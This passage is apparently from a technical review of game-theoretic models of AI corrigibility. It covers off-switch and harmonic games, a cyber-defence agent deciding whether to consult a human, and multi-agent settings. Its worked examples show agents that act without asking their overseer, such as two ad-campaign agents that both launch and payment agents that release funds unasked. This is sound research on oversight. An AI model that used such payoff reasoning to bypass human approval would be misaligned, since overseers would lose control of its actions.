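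The name "harmonic game" comes from *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010), which shows how to split any finite game into three parts: one that works like a common interest, one that represents conflict, and one that has no effect on strategy. A harmonic game has no common-interest part. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) also treats harmonic games as the counterpart of games with aligned interests.

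The table above is harmonic only in a loose sense. Candogan and colleagues proved that in a harmonic game, choosing every move with equal probability is always an equilibrium, and agent 1's three-quarters rule violates that condition. But the table's best replies still run in a cycle, which is the property that matters for asking.

Agents that are unsure which of the two tables is true are also unsure whether their interests conflict. Below, r is the probability they assign to the monotone table.

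Both agents asking is an equilibrium when p ≥ (1 + r)/2. To see why, suppose agent 2 asks. Agent 1 then never does worse by asking than by taking B, so we only need to compare asking with A. In the monotone table, asking gives agent 1 an expected 2(1 − p) less than A, because the human sometimes picks the worst outcome. In the harmonic table, asking gives it 2p − 1 more than A. Weighting these differences by r and 1 − r gives the condition.

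If agent 1 asks, agent 2 must prefer asking to both A and B. Compared with A, asking loses 1 − p in the monotone table and gains p in the harmonic one, so agent 2 needs p ≥ r. Compared with B, asking gains p in the monotone table and loses 1 − p in the harmonic one, so agent 2 also needs p ≥ 1 − r. Agent 1's condition, p ≥ (1 + r)/2, already implies p ≥ r. Both asking is therefore an equilibrium when p is at least (1 + r)/2 and at least 1 − r.

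Above those limits, both agents asking is the only equilibrium, provided the human is not perfect. Agent 1 does better by asking than by taking B, whatever agent 2 does, so we can delete B from agent 1's options. Agent 2 then also does better by asking than by taking B. In the remaining table, asking is agent 1's dominant move, and agent 2's best reply is to ask.

The human must be right at least two thirds of the time in the most favourable case, which is now r = 1/3. The requirement rises to 75% at r = 0.5 and 90% at r = 0.8. The corrigible region covers a sixth of the diagram, slightly more than for the robots that always agree. This suggests that a possible conflict makes agents more willing to accept supervision, which would be surprising, but the result depends on payoffs that a real human could not deliver.

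### How a better human can lead to less asking

Dable-Heath and colleagues marked a part of the diagram as "counterintuitive" because an agent there asks more often as the human becomes less reliable. The effect is easiest to see when the agents are certain that they are in the harmonic game, so that r = 0. Their table is then as follows:

| | Agent 2 takes A | Agent 2 takes B | Agent 2 asks |
|---|---|---|---|
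| Agent 1 takes A | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 2 + p, 2 + p |
| Agent 1 takes B | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 1 + 3p, 1 + 3p |
| Agent 1 asks | 2 + 2p, 1 + 2p | 1 + 2p, 2 + 2p | 1 + 3p, 1 + 3p |

If p is below ½, neither agent asks, and both play the mixed strategies of the base game. If p is between ½ and 1, there is again only one equilibrium, in which Agent 1 randomizes between A and asking, and Agent 2 randomizes between B and asking.

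For agent 1 to mix, A and asking must be worth the same to it. Otherwise it would use only the better one. When agent 2 takes B, agent 1 loses 2(1 − p) by asking instead of taking A, and when agent 2 asks, agent 1 gains 2p − 1 by asking too. If w is the probability that agent 2 asks, agent 1 is indifferent when

w(2p − 1) = (1 − w) × 2(1 − p), which gives w = 2(1 − p).

Agent 1's strategy follows from agent 2's payoffs in the same way. By asking instead of taking B, agent 2 gains p if agent 1 takes A and loses 1 − p if agent 1 asks. The expected gain and expected loss are equal when agent 1 asks with probability p.

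| Human is right, p | Agent 1 asks | Agent 2 asks | Both ask | At least one asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.92 |

As the human improves from 60% to 90% reliable, agent 2's rate of asking falls from 80% to 20%, even though agent 2 trusts the human more and its expected payoff rises from 2.72 to 3.62. The rate falls because the improvement makes asking more attractive to agent 1, whether agent 2 asks or takes B. If agent 2 kept its old strategy, agent 1 would ask every time, and agent 2 would then do better by always taking B. The balance returns only when agent 2 takes B more often, because agent 1 does worse by asking when agent 2 takes B.

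This is a general property of mixed equilibria. *An Answer for the Self-test on Mixed Strategies* (Rasmusen, 1996), a teaching note, illustrates it with a simpler example from tennis. The server chooses between forehand and backhand, and the receiver tries to anticipate the choice. Raising one of the receiver's payoffs to 90 changes only the server's odds, because the receiver's odds depend on what keeps the server indifferent.

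It also means that how often an agent asks in a mixed equilibrium is a poor measure of how much it wants supervision. Agent 2 is indifferent between asking and taking B throughout this range, so it would lose nothing by always doing one or the other. Dable-Heath and colleagues nonetheless describe the agent's "preference" for acting under supervision as rising and falling.

Rasmusen (2005), in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, calls this indifference a troubling objection to mixed strategies, because a player's own payoff gives it no reason to choose the exact odds that the equilibrium requires. One remedy he offers is to imagine a population of identical players, some of whom always make one move and the rest another. A figure of 20% would then mean that one in five copies of agent 2 always asks and the other four never do. An engineer who tested a single copy could therefore find that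 it always defers or that it never does.

### The rest of the diagram

Similar calculations fill in the diagram for agents that are unsure which table is true. When the human is better than a coin toss but not perfect, there are four cases:

| Human's reliability | Agent 1 asks | Agent 2 asks |
|---|---|---|
| p below r | never | never |
| p between r and (1 + r)/2 | (1 − p)/(1 − r) | 2(p − r)/(1 − r) |
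| p between (1 + r)/2 and 1 − r | p/(1 − r) | 2(1 − p)/(1 − r) |
| p above both (1 + r)/2 and 1 − r | always | always |

When p is below r, both agents are confident enough in the monotone table to take A. When p is between (1 + r)/2 and 1 − r, which requires r < 1/3, agent 2 asks less as the human improves, as it did when the conflict was certain.

As p rises from r to (1 + r)/2, agent 1 asks less often and agent 2 asks more often. At r = 0.5, for example, agent 1's rate of asking falls from 90% to 60% as p rises from 0.55 to 0.7, while agent 2's rises from 20% to 80%. Both agents randomize between A and asking in this range. Agent 2 wants to match agent 1's choice and agent 1 wants to avoid a match, so for any pair of fixed choices, one of them would want to switch, much as in the harmonic game itself.

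Agent 1's rate of asking continues to fall until it reaches 50% at p = 0.75. Just above that point, both agents ask every time. An engineer who improved the supervisor's training step by step would see agent 1 ask less and less before this jump, and might reasonably conclude that the training was making matters worse.

Dable-Heath and colleagues say in their discussion that when a conflict is possible, the agents prefer supervision less as the supervisor becomes more rational. The formulas support a narrower claim. In both mixed cases, a more rational supervisor makes one agent ask less and the other ask more, and no part of the diagram with p above ½ has both agents asking less as the supervisor improves.

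### A human who can choose only one outcome

The two agents' payoffs in the harmonic game add up to 5 in every outcome, so when one agent gets 4, the other gets 1. Yet the entry for both asking gives each agent 1 + 3p. When p = 0.9, that is 3.7 each, or 7.4 in total. With a perfect human (p = 1), it would be 4 each, but no outcome gives both agents 4.

These impossible entries, which arise because the model takes each agent's maximum separately, also affect the mixed equilibrium. At p = 0.9 and r = 0, agent 1's expected payoff is 2.98 and agent 2's is 3.62. Together these make 6.6, although the agents' combined payoff can be at most 5. In general, their expected payoffs total 3 + 4p, which exceeds 5 whenever the human is better than a coin toss (p > 0.5).

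Suppose instead that the human must pick one outcome and shares agent 1's preferences. With probability p she picks the available outcome best for agent 1, and otherwise she picks the worst. Since the payoffs add up to 5, the best outcome for agent 1 is the worst for agent 2. Agent 1's entries in the table stay the same, but agent 2 now gets its minimum with probability p.

A reliable human is then bad news for agent 2, which can do better by tossing a coin between A and B. Rasmusen explains the principle with an army that can attack in the north, attack in the south or stay on the defensive. Defence guarantees a payoff of 1. An attack is worth 4 if the enemy prepares for the wrong place and 0 otherwise, so choosing the place by a coin toss is worth 2 on average, whatever the enemy does. Defence is never the best choice, even though neither attack by itself is always better. For agent 2,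 with p = 0.9, asking plays the part of defence:

| Agent 1's move | Agent 2 expects from asking | Agent 2 expects from a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Takes A | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Takes B | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Asks | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The coin toss is better in every row, and the same holds for any p above ½, so agent 2 never asks. In the new equilibrium, agent 2 takes A with probability 1 − p and B with probability p, while agent 1 takes A or asks with probability ½ each.

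Agent 1 expects 2 + p and agent 2 expects 3 − p, so the payoffs again add up to 5. Each agent expects 2.5 without a human, so everything agent 1 gains from supervision comes from agent 2. Agent 2 now never asks, however reliable the human is, so its asking rate no longer falls from 80% to 20%. Agent 1 still doesn't ask a more reliable human more often, because its asking rate has to keep agent 2 indifferent between A and B, and the human's reliability doesn't affect that comparison.

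Dable-Heath and colleagues' general framework allows for this kind of human. One of the four subgames gives agent 1 its maximum payoff and agent 2 its minimum, and in the harmonic game a single real outcome always produces both. But the diagram assumes one shared belief p, which excludes that subgame.

The correction matters even more when the agents are unsure which table is true. Suppose agent 1 asks, and the human shares agent 1's preferences in both tables. Compared with taking A, asking changes agent 2's payoff only when the human errs, lowering it by 1 in the monotone table and raising it by 1 in the harmonic table. Compared with taking B, asking changes agent 2's payoff only when the human is right, raising it by 1 in the monotone table and lowering it by 1 in the harmonic table.

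So agent 2 prefers A to asking if the monotone table is more likely, and B to asking if the harmonic table is more likely. It is willing to ask only at exactly r = 0.5, where it is indifferent among all three moves. Both agents asking is an equilibrium there, but so is agent 1 asking while agent 2 takes A. With an imperfect human who must choose one outcome, the corrigible region that covered a sixth of the diagram disappears.

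The agents still don't both ask if the human sides with agent 2. If agent 2 asks and p is above ½, then in both tables agent 1 does worse by asking than by taking A, so it takes A. A neutral human who tries to maximise the agents' total payoff doesn't help either. She has no reason to prefer any outcome in the harmonic table, so her choice there is effectively random. If agent 2 asks, agent 1 then expects 2.5 in the harmonic table whether it asks or takes A, and it does better with A in the monotone table. If the agents are certain of the harmonic table, agent 2 takes B, because when agent 1 asks, agent 2 expects 3 from B and only 2.5 from asking too.

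These calculations assume an extreme conflict, in which one agent can gain only what the other loses. If some outcomes were better for both agents than what they get on their own, a human who reliably chose those outcomes could still give each agent a reason to ask. The table that Dable-Heath and colleagues chose contains no such outcomes.

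## When does an agent facing an adversary ask for supervision?

In the harmonic game, a human could help one agent only at the other's expense. That problem doesn't arise in network security, where only the defender has a supervisor. Dable-Heath and colleagues model this case as a separate game, in which a human advises a defender facing an adversary.

A defending agent can harm its own side. An agent that guards a network may have access to critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone intended it, and may disrupt it to remove an intruder. Even routine countermeasures involve such trade-offs. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* that isolating or rebuilding a compromised machine limits the intrusion but can cut off legitimate users, while leaving it alone to avoid downtime raises the risk of a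 data leak. They also note that little research has examined whether such agents follow human priorities.

### Who knows what

The adversary chooses between two moves, α and β. The defender has the same two moves and can also ask. The three players know different things:

| Player | Knows | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | the true base game | what the defender believes, or that a human advises it |
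| Defender | how likely each base game is, and how the adversary would play it | the true base game, or the adversary's move |
| Human | the true base game and the adversary's move | |

The adversary thinks it is in an ordinary two-player game, so it plays an equilibrium strategy of the base game. The human is p-rational, as before, and judges the moves by the defender's payoffs.

The base game is symmetric, which means that the table looks the same from either player's side. Four numbers, (a,b,c,d), describe it. The adversary's payoff comes first in each cell:

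| | Defender takes α | Defender takes β |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary takes α | a, a | b, c |
| Adversary takes β | c, b | d, d |

If the adversary takes α, the defender gets a by taking α and c by taking β. If the adversary takes β, the defender gets b by taking α and d by taking β. The human therefore chooses between a and c in the first case, and between b and d in the second. She serves only the defender, so in this model she no longer gives two rivals their best outcomes at once.

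Dable-Heath and colleagues chose symmetric games to capture the non-cooperative nature of the setting, but these are an odd choice for modelling an attack. Mujtaba and colleagues note that research on automated cyber defence typically uses zero-sum games. In a symmetric zero-sum game of this size, a and d must be 0 and b must equal −c. The defender's advantage from taking α is then −c whatever the adversary does, so one move is always at least as good as the other and the defender can choose without predicting the adversary's move. Such a game can't describe a guard who must guess which of two doors a thief will try.

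This objection doesn't affect the condition for asking, which depends only on the defender's own payoffs and the probability of each adversary move. Symmetry matters only when those probabilities must be derived from an equilibrium of the base game.

### The condition for asking

The defender has an incentive to ask if asking has a higher expected payoff than both α and β (Theorem 1). Dable-Heath and colleagues write this condition as two long inequalities, which become much shorter if we collect their terms into two quantities.

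Let G be the defender's expected gain from α over β, counting the gain as 0 whenever β is better. The expectation is over all combinations of base game and adversary move. Let L be the same quantity with α and β swapped.

Compared with taking α, asking helps when β is better and the human is right, and hurts when α is better and the human errs. The expected difference is pL − (1 − p)G. Compared with taking β, the difference is pG − (1 − p)L. Both are positive when

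p > max(G, L) / (G + L).

The defender asks for supervision when the human's reliability, p, is greater than the share of the total stakes on the side of the defender's own best guess. Compared with acting alone, asking gains it p(G + L) − max(G, L), where G and L are the stakes on the two sides and the larger is on the side of its best guess.

If a = b and c = d = 0, the adversary's move makes no difference and the game reduces to the off-switch game. In the earlier example of a program that risks a loss of 20 by deleting a folder, G is 0.9 and L is 2, so the threshold is 0.69.

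### Perfect, random and contrary humans

Dable-Heath and colleagues draw three corollaries from the theorem, for p = 1, p = ½ and p = 0.

With a perfect human, they conclude that the defender will want to ask whenever it is at all uncertain about the payoffs in the pairs (a,c) and (b,d). They suggest that a designer need only give the defender this uncertainty and a belief that the human is fully rational. But the threshold is below 1 only if G and L are both positive, so the defender must be unsure which move is better. Suppose it doesn't know whether the base game is (4,3,2,1) or (4,2,3,1). It is then uncertain about b and c, but α beats β by 2 in the first game and by 1 in the second, whatever the adversary does, so L is 0 and the threshold is 1. Asking a perfect human gains the defender nothing, and asking a human who is right 99% of the time leaves it slightly worse off.

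Uncertainty about the payoffs isn't necessary either. Suppose the defender knows that the game is (2,4,3,1), where its better move is β against α and α against β. If the adversary takes α three quarters of the time, as it does in the game's mixed equilibrium, then G = ¼ × 3 and L = ¾ × 1. Both equal 0.75, so the threshold is ½ and the defender gains by asking any human who does better than a coin toss. The human can help because she has seen the adversary's move.

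In any mixed equilibrium where the adversary's odds keep the defender indifferent between α and β, G equals L. An adversary that randomizes to be unpredictable therefore also makes the defender as willing as possible to ask for supervision.

At p = ½ the human chooses at random. The larger of G and L is at least half their sum, so asking is never better than acting, and the two tie only when G = L. The second corollary is therefore correct.

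The third corollary, that the defender never has an incentive to ask a human who always picks the worse move, is also correct. However, the printed proof is wrong because it includes the claim that the two differences sum to zero. If they did, asking would be better than one move whenever it was worse than the other. At p = 0, the differences are −G and −L, neither of which can be positive. For example, if G = 2 and L = 1, asking is worth 2 less than α and 1 less than β.

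### An adversary that knows the game

The theorem has a more serious problem in how it treats the adversary. It averages the payoffs over the possible base games, separately averages the adversary's play over the same games, and multiplies the two averages. This is wrong because the adversary knows the true game and adapts to it, so its moves and the defender's payoffs vary together. Multiplying the averages would be correct if the adversary played the same way in every game.

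One of the pairs of games that Dable-Heath and colleagues plot shows how much this can matter. In the first game, (4,3,2,1), α is dominant for both players, and both do best when both take it. The second, (2,4,3,1), is a version of the game known as the battle of the sexes. Both players want to choose different moves, but each would rather be the one that takes α. The second game has three equilibria, and the threshold depends on which one the adversary plays. If the two games are equally likely, the thresholds are:

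| Adversary's play in the second game | Theorem as stated | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| always α | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| α three quarters of the time | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| always β | 0.88 | 1 |

In the middle row, the defender benefits from β only when the second game is true and the adversary takes α. The adversary takes α three quarters of the time in the second game, but the theorem uses the average across both games, seven eighths, which makes L too large. The theorem also makes G too small, because it spreads the adversary's β moves over both games although they occur only in the second, where α has its biggest advantage.

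If the human is right 76% of the time, the stated formula gives the defender an expected gain of about 0.05 from asking, but the exact calculation gives an expected loss of about 0.05.

In the last row, the error changes the conclusion. The adversary takes α in the first game and β in the second, and the defender's best reply is α both times. No human can improve on that, but under the stated formula, the defender would ask any human who is right more than 88% of the time.

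We correct the theorem by multiplying the payoffs by the adversary's odds within each game before averaging over the games. The short condition with G and L stays the same. The theorem needs no correction for an adversary with a fixed routine, which Dable-Heath and colleagues suggest as a model of more basic attacks.

The result also depends on the adversary not knowing about the human. Suppose both sides know that they are playing the battle of the sexes, and the human is right 90% of the time. Against a defender that always asks, the adversary expects 3.8 from α and 2.8 from β, so an adversary that knew about the human would always take α. The defender would then be sure of this and would get 3 from taking β but only 2.9 from asking, so always asking would no longer be an equilibrium strategy.

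### From two games to many

Dable-Heath and colleagues plotted where the defender asks for supervision in two pairs of base games. The first pair is (4,3,2,1) and the battle of the sexes, and the second is (4,3,2,1) and (2,3,4,1), known as hero. As in the battle of the sexes, the players in hero want to choose different moves, but each prefers to be the one that takes β. With equal odds and a mixed equilibrium in hero, the theorem as stated gives a threshold of 0.63 and the exact calculation gives 0.75.

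The shape of the corrigible region can differ greatly between pairs of games, but the defender typically becomes more likely to ask as it becomes less sure which game it is in. The pair with the battle of the sexes is an exception if the adversary plays the mixed equilibrium. The threshold then falls steadily as that game becomes more likely, and reaches its lowest value, ½, when the defender is certain of it. The defender still asks at that point because it is unsure what move the adversary will make.

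Dable-Heath and colleagues repeated the calculation for every pair of symmetric games with two moves. For each pair, and each combination of belief and human reliability, they scored a move 1 if no other move had a higher expected payoff and 0 otherwise. They averaged the scores over all pairs, then subtracted the higher of the averages for α and β from the average for asking. A positive result means that asking is a best choice in more pairs than either of the defender's own moves.

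The defender prefers to ask for supervision when the human is close to rational and the defender is unsure which game it faces. These cases form a rough triangle with an almost straight edge, so each equal increase in uncertainty about the game lets the defender tolerate about the same additional human error. The results exclude humans with p below ½, whom the defender never prefers to ask.

We can't infer much about a particular defender from an average like this. If the payoffs are the numbers 1 to 4 in some order, there are 24 symmetric games and 276 pairs of different games. In 30 of those pairs, the same move is dominant in both games, so whatever the defender believes, it has no reason to ask an imperfect human. The scores also don't measure how much is at stake, since asking gets the same score whether it is better by a hundredth of a unit or by 2 units. Dable-Heath and colleagues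 present the average as an illustration and advise designers to compute the region for their own case.

They also tried games with three moves, using a random sample of pairs because listing them all would take too much computation. A corrigible region still appears, but its edge is curved. They attribute the curve to an irrational human giving the defender less useful information. The error rule may also contribute. If a human who errs still picks the worst available option, her mistakes are likely to be more harmful with three moves than with two.

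When the defender has more moves, it has to compare asking with each move it could make by itself. That would take many comparisons in CybORG, a simulated network that researchers use to train defending agents. In Mujtaba and colleagues' version, the defender has 178 possible actions in a network of 16 machines and 673 in a network of 61.

Dable-Heath and colleagues estimate that the number of terms in each comparison grows in proportion to the number of adversaries. That holds if the adversaries' effects on the defender add up. If the effects interact, there is a term for every combination of moves, so ten adversaries with two moves each produce 1,024 terms. With more adversaries, their equilibrium also becomes harder to find, so a designer would probably have to assume how they behave.

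Dable-Heath and colleagues expect defenders in these larger settings to be less corrigible, because they would gain less information from the human. But an uncertain defender should still want to ask a perfect human, however many moves and adversaries there are. As in the earlier correction, this requires the defender to be unsure which of its moves is best.

### Defending a real network

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, describe a mistake that a supervisor might prevent. A defending agent sees many files being renamed on an important server, takes this for ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming was an approved migration, and the isolation interrupts a service that customers use.

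A simplified version of this decision fits the adversary game. α is isolating the server, β is leaving it connected, and the adversary either attacks this server or doesn't. The loss is 1 if the agent isolates the server unnecessarily and D if it fails to isolate it during an attack. Most intrusion detection alarms are false, and *Cry Wolf* (2020) cites false alarm rates above 95%. If 5% of alarms are real, G is 0.05 × D and L is 0.95.

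| Cost of a missed attack, D | Defender's own best move | Asks if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | leave connected | 0.79 |
| 19 | either | 0.50 |
| 100 | isolate | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | isolate | 0.98 |

The defender is most willing to ask when its two possible mistakes, missing an attack and isolating the server needlessly, have the same expected harm. When a missed attack would be catastrophic, it isolates the server without asking, even though 19 alarms in 20 are false. That is the right decision if the designer has specified the harm of each mistake correctly. But if the designer leaves out some of the harm from an outage, such as the effect on a hospital that depends on the server, the defender will be too quick to act alone in the cases where its action is most drastic.

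Human analysts' accuracy is in the range where these thresholds matter. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, states that experienced analysts working under time pressure typically catch 85–90% of real attacks and correctly reject 70–80% of false alarms. Whether the threshold is 0.73 or 0.79 in the battle of the sexes, or 0.79 or 0.84 in the table above, could therefore determine whether a defender asks for supervision.

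The AI agent tested in *SIR-Bench* caught 97.1% of attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms, so a human with only the same information may have little to add. In the adversary game, the human is useful because she knows the true payoffs and sees the adversary's move. A real analyst can know things the agent doesn't, for example that a colleague has scheduled a migration. But she usually has to infer the attacker's moves from alerts, and even the simulated alerts in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) include false alarms and miss some attacks.

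The game also assumes that asking does no damage and gets an immediate answer. Kang and colleagues propose that operators measure the probability that a qualified person can override an agent within a set time. If the defender loses nothing by waiting and can fall back on its own best move when no answer arrives, slow humans make asking less valuable but never harmful. If the attack spreads during the wait and does damage k, the defender should ask only when p(G + L) − max(G, L) is greater than k. With D = 19 and a human who is right 80% of the time, the left side is 0.57, so the defender should act alone if the delay does more than about half the damage of an unnecessary outage.

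A penalty for asking can also be useful. Dable-Heath and colleagues observe that an agent that asks before every action is hardly autonomous, and they leave it to engineers to work out how to make it ask only in critical cases. One way is to impose a fixed penalty for each question. Because G and L grow with the stakes and the penalty doesn't, the defender would stop asking about minor decisions first.

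Asking about every alert can make security worse as well as slower. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models an automated system that sends alerts to an analyst who is 90% accurate. When the analyst has time for only 12% of the alert volume, the system detects 97.1% of attacks and acts on false alarms with a probability of 12.6%. When the analyst reviews every alert, that probability falls to 0.7%, but detection falls to 88.5% because the analyst wrongly dismisses some real attacks. *Cry Wolf* cites research showing that people perform worse when most alarms are false, so a defender that asks too often may also reduce the p it relies on.

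Some proposed systems use a calculation to decide whether to ask a human, as in the game. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a system that computes a score from the quality of the explanation, the strength of the evidence and consistency with policy, then uses it to decide whether to act or refer the case to a human. The score measures how well supported an action is, while G and L also depend on how bad a mistake would be.

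Government advice takes the decision about when to ask away from the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) recommends human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that joint guidance from several agencies in May 2026 makes system designers responsible for deciding which actions need approval. Under such a rule, a defender would have to ask before isolating an important server even when D is 1,000 and the human is right 90% of the time. The defender would calculate that acting without asking is better, so its uncertainty wouldn't be enough to make it ask, and the designers would need another way to enforce the rule.

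## If each agent would ask on its own, will the group ask?

A company that runs several AI agents will probably test them one at a time. If every agent hands its decision to a human when tested alone, the company would like to conclude that the agents will also do so when they work together. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this inference is valid when the total value of the agents' actions is the sum of their individual values. They also give an example in which two agents that would each ask when alone both act without asking when together.

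### One true payoff, two opinions about it

In the multi-agent off-switch game, each agent controls one action and can act, ask the human, or switch itself off. Both agents move at the same time. If only agent 1's action goes ahead, both agents and the human receive u₁. If only agent 2's goes ahead, they all receive u₂, and if neither does, they receive 0. If both go ahead, they all receive f(u₁, u₂), where f is a composition function that turns the two separate values into a joint one.

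The human knows the true values. The agents don't, and each has its own belief about u₁ and its own belief about u₂. They know each other's beliefs. The table shows which outcome follows from each pair of moves, or which outcomes the human can choose from:

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | f | u₁ or f | u₁ |
| Agent 1 asks | u₂ or f | 0, u₁, u₂ or f | 0 or u₁ |
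| Agent 1 is off | u₂ | 0 or u₂ | 0 |

The human follows the softmax rule, extended to more than two options, so she picks an option worth v with probability proportional to e^(v/β). With four options, she can make small mistakes as well as large ones, whereas the p-rational human of Dable-Heath and colleagues picks either the best outcome or the worst.

The composition function matters only if the human sometimes makes mistakes, so all the failures described below require a fallible human. An agent that asks gives her every option she would have had if it had acted or switched off, plus at least one more. A human who never erred would choose the best of these, so asking would never be worse than acting or switching off. Agrawal and colleagues make this point for agents that are certain of the payoffs, but because it holds for every possible pair of values, it also applies to uncertain agents.

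### What counts as a corrigible group

An agent is individually corrigible if it would ask when every other agent is switched off. This is the same test as in the one-agent game, so for a Gaussian belief it means that the expected value lies within σ²/(2β) of zero.

A group is corrigible if it meets two conditions. First, it must be an equilibrium for all agents to ask. Second, in every equilibrium where no agent randomizes its move, each agent must like asking at least as much as any other move. The second condition excludes groups that also have such an equilibrium in which some agent prefers another move to asking.

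Dable-Heath and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires both agents asking to be the only equilibrium. Any game that meets their definition also meets this one, but the reverse isn't true, because this one allows harmless ties between asking and acting. It also leaves out mixed strategies, so in principle a group could meet it and still have a second equilibrium in which the agents sometimes act alone.

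Agrawal and colleagues call a group incorrigible if it has an equilibrium in which some agent strictly prefers another move to asking. Under their definitions, a game with no equilibrium in fixed moves is neither corrigible nor incorrigible, and one of their diagrams contains a region of such games. The definition of incorrigibility also treats an agent that switches itself off the same as one that acts without asking, although only the agent that acts overrides the human.

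### When the values add up

The favourable case is f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂. For instance, two agents might tidy separate databases, where the benefit or harm of one job does not depend on the other.

The proof depends on the softmax rule giving the human the same probabilities over the four options as if she decided on each action separately. Her weight on allowing both actions is e^((u₁+u₂)/β), which is e^(u₁/β) multiplied by e^(u₂/β). Her other weights are e^(u₁/β) for allowing only action 1, e^(u₂/β) for allowing only action 2, and 1 for allowing neither. Two separate decisions would produce the same four weights. For example, with β = 1, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1, she would allow action 1 73% of the time and action 2 27% of the time if she decided on each separately. When she chooses among all four options, she allows both actions 20% of the time, which is 0.73 × 0.27.

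The value of both agents asking is therefore the value of agent 1 asking alone plus the value of agent 2 asking alone. If agent 1 acts while agent 2 asks, the total is the value of agent 1 acting alone plus the value of agent 2 asking alone. When agent 1 compares the two totals, agent 2's term cancels, leaving the comparison agent 1 would make by itself. The same happens if agent 2 acts or is off.

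So if each agent is individually corrigible, asking is a best reply to anything the other does, and it is an equilibrium for both to ask. Conversely, if it is an equilibrium for both to ask, removing the common term shows that each agent would ask alone. When values add up, individual corrigibility is therefore necessary and sufficient for group corrigibility.

If each agent strictly prefers asking when alone, asking is strictly dominant in the group. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that both agents asking is then the only equilibrium in fixed moves. It is also the only equilibrium of any kind, because a strictly dominant move beats every mixture. The game therefore also passes the stricter test of Dable-Heath and colleagues.

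The theorem holds for agents' beliefs of any shape and extends to any number of agents. But it assumes that the human chooses as carefully among four options as between two. If her β rises when she has more options to compare, the terms no longer cancel.

The cancellation also holds for the p-rational human, because the best of the four sums combines the two best parts and the worst combines the two worst. The factory robots with shared aims have additive payoffs, so that example could not have shown the kind of failure that Agrawal and colleagues found.

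### What an agent adds to what the other has done

For other composition functions, we can ask what agent 1 should do if agent 2 has already acted. If agent 1 switches itself off, the payoff is u₂. If it acts, the payoff is f(u₁, u₂). The difference is agent 1's marginal contribution:

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂.

Subtracting u₂ from the value of every option leaves agent 1 with an action worth z, an off switch worth 0 and the option of asking a human to choose between them. The softmax human responds only to the difference in value between two options, so the subtraction doesn't change her behaviour. This is the one-agent off-switch game with z in place of U. So when agent 2 acts, agent 1 asks if and only if z passes the test for a single agent. Agrawal and colleagues call this the marginal contribution principle.

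When f adds the agents' values, z equals u₁, so agent 1 has already passed the test. With any other f, testing the agent in isolation shows how it treats an action worth u₁, but in the group the action is worth z.

The smallest departure from a plain sum is an added constant, f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂ + c. A positive c could be a set-up cost that the agents pay only once if both act. Suppose agent 1 expects 0.4 from its own action, σ and β are both 1, and c is 0.15. Alone, agent 1 asks, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's marginal contribution has a mean of 0.55, so agent 1 acts without asking. If agent 2 also expects 0.4 from its own action, both acting without asking is an equilibrium.

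An agent that expects 0.6 from its action would not ask when alone, but it may ask in a group. If the two agents' actions interfere with each other, so that c is −0.15, its contribution falls to 0.45 and it asks once the other has acted.

The composition function excludes the important case where neither action has any value without the other, such as a payment that goes out only if two agents both release it. Agrawal and colleagues' own principle implies that failure can emerge in this case, although they state in a footnote that it cannot. Suppose each agent believes the payment is worth 1 on average, with σ = β = 1. When the other agent is off, every move is worth 0, so each agent passes the individual test by a tie. When the other has released the payment, releasing it too is worth 1 and asking is worth 0.87, so it is an equilibrium for both agents to release the payment without asking.

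### Two advertising campaigns

The main example concerns a firm that can run two advertising campaigns. Each agent controls one campaign and can launch it, ask the marketing manager, or scrap it. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, with 40% going to the first and 60% to the second, so

f(u₁, u₂) = 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂.

Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other's. It expects 0.48 from its own and −0.48 from the other, in both cases with a spread of 1. The manager knows the true profits and has β = 1. The table lists agent 1's expected payoff first in each cell:

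| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

The two numbers in a cell differ because the agents disagree about what the firm will earn. In reality, both agents would receive the same amount.

Each agent is individually corrigible: with the other agent off, it gets 0.49 by asking and 0.48 by launching. But it isn't an equilibrium for both to ask. If agent 2 asks, agent 1 gets 0.41 by launching and 0.39 by asking, so it launches. When agent 1 launches, agent 2 gets 0.10 by launching and 0.03 by asking, so it launches too.

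No other equilibrium exists, even in mixed strategies. Agent 2 always does better by asking than by scrapping its campaign, so we can delete that column. In the remaining game, launching is agent 1's dominant move, and agent 2's best reply is to launch too.

The marginal contribution principle gives the same answer without the table. If agent 2 launches, agent 1's contribution is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂, or 0.4(u₁ − u₂). For agent 2 it is 0.6(u₂ − u₁). The limits follow from the variances, which are 0.32 and 0.72:

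| | Mean of marginal contribution | Limit for asking |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384 | 0.32/2 = 0.16 |
| Agent 2 | 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.576 | 0.72/2 = 0.36 |

Both means are well above their limits, so each agent launches if the other does.

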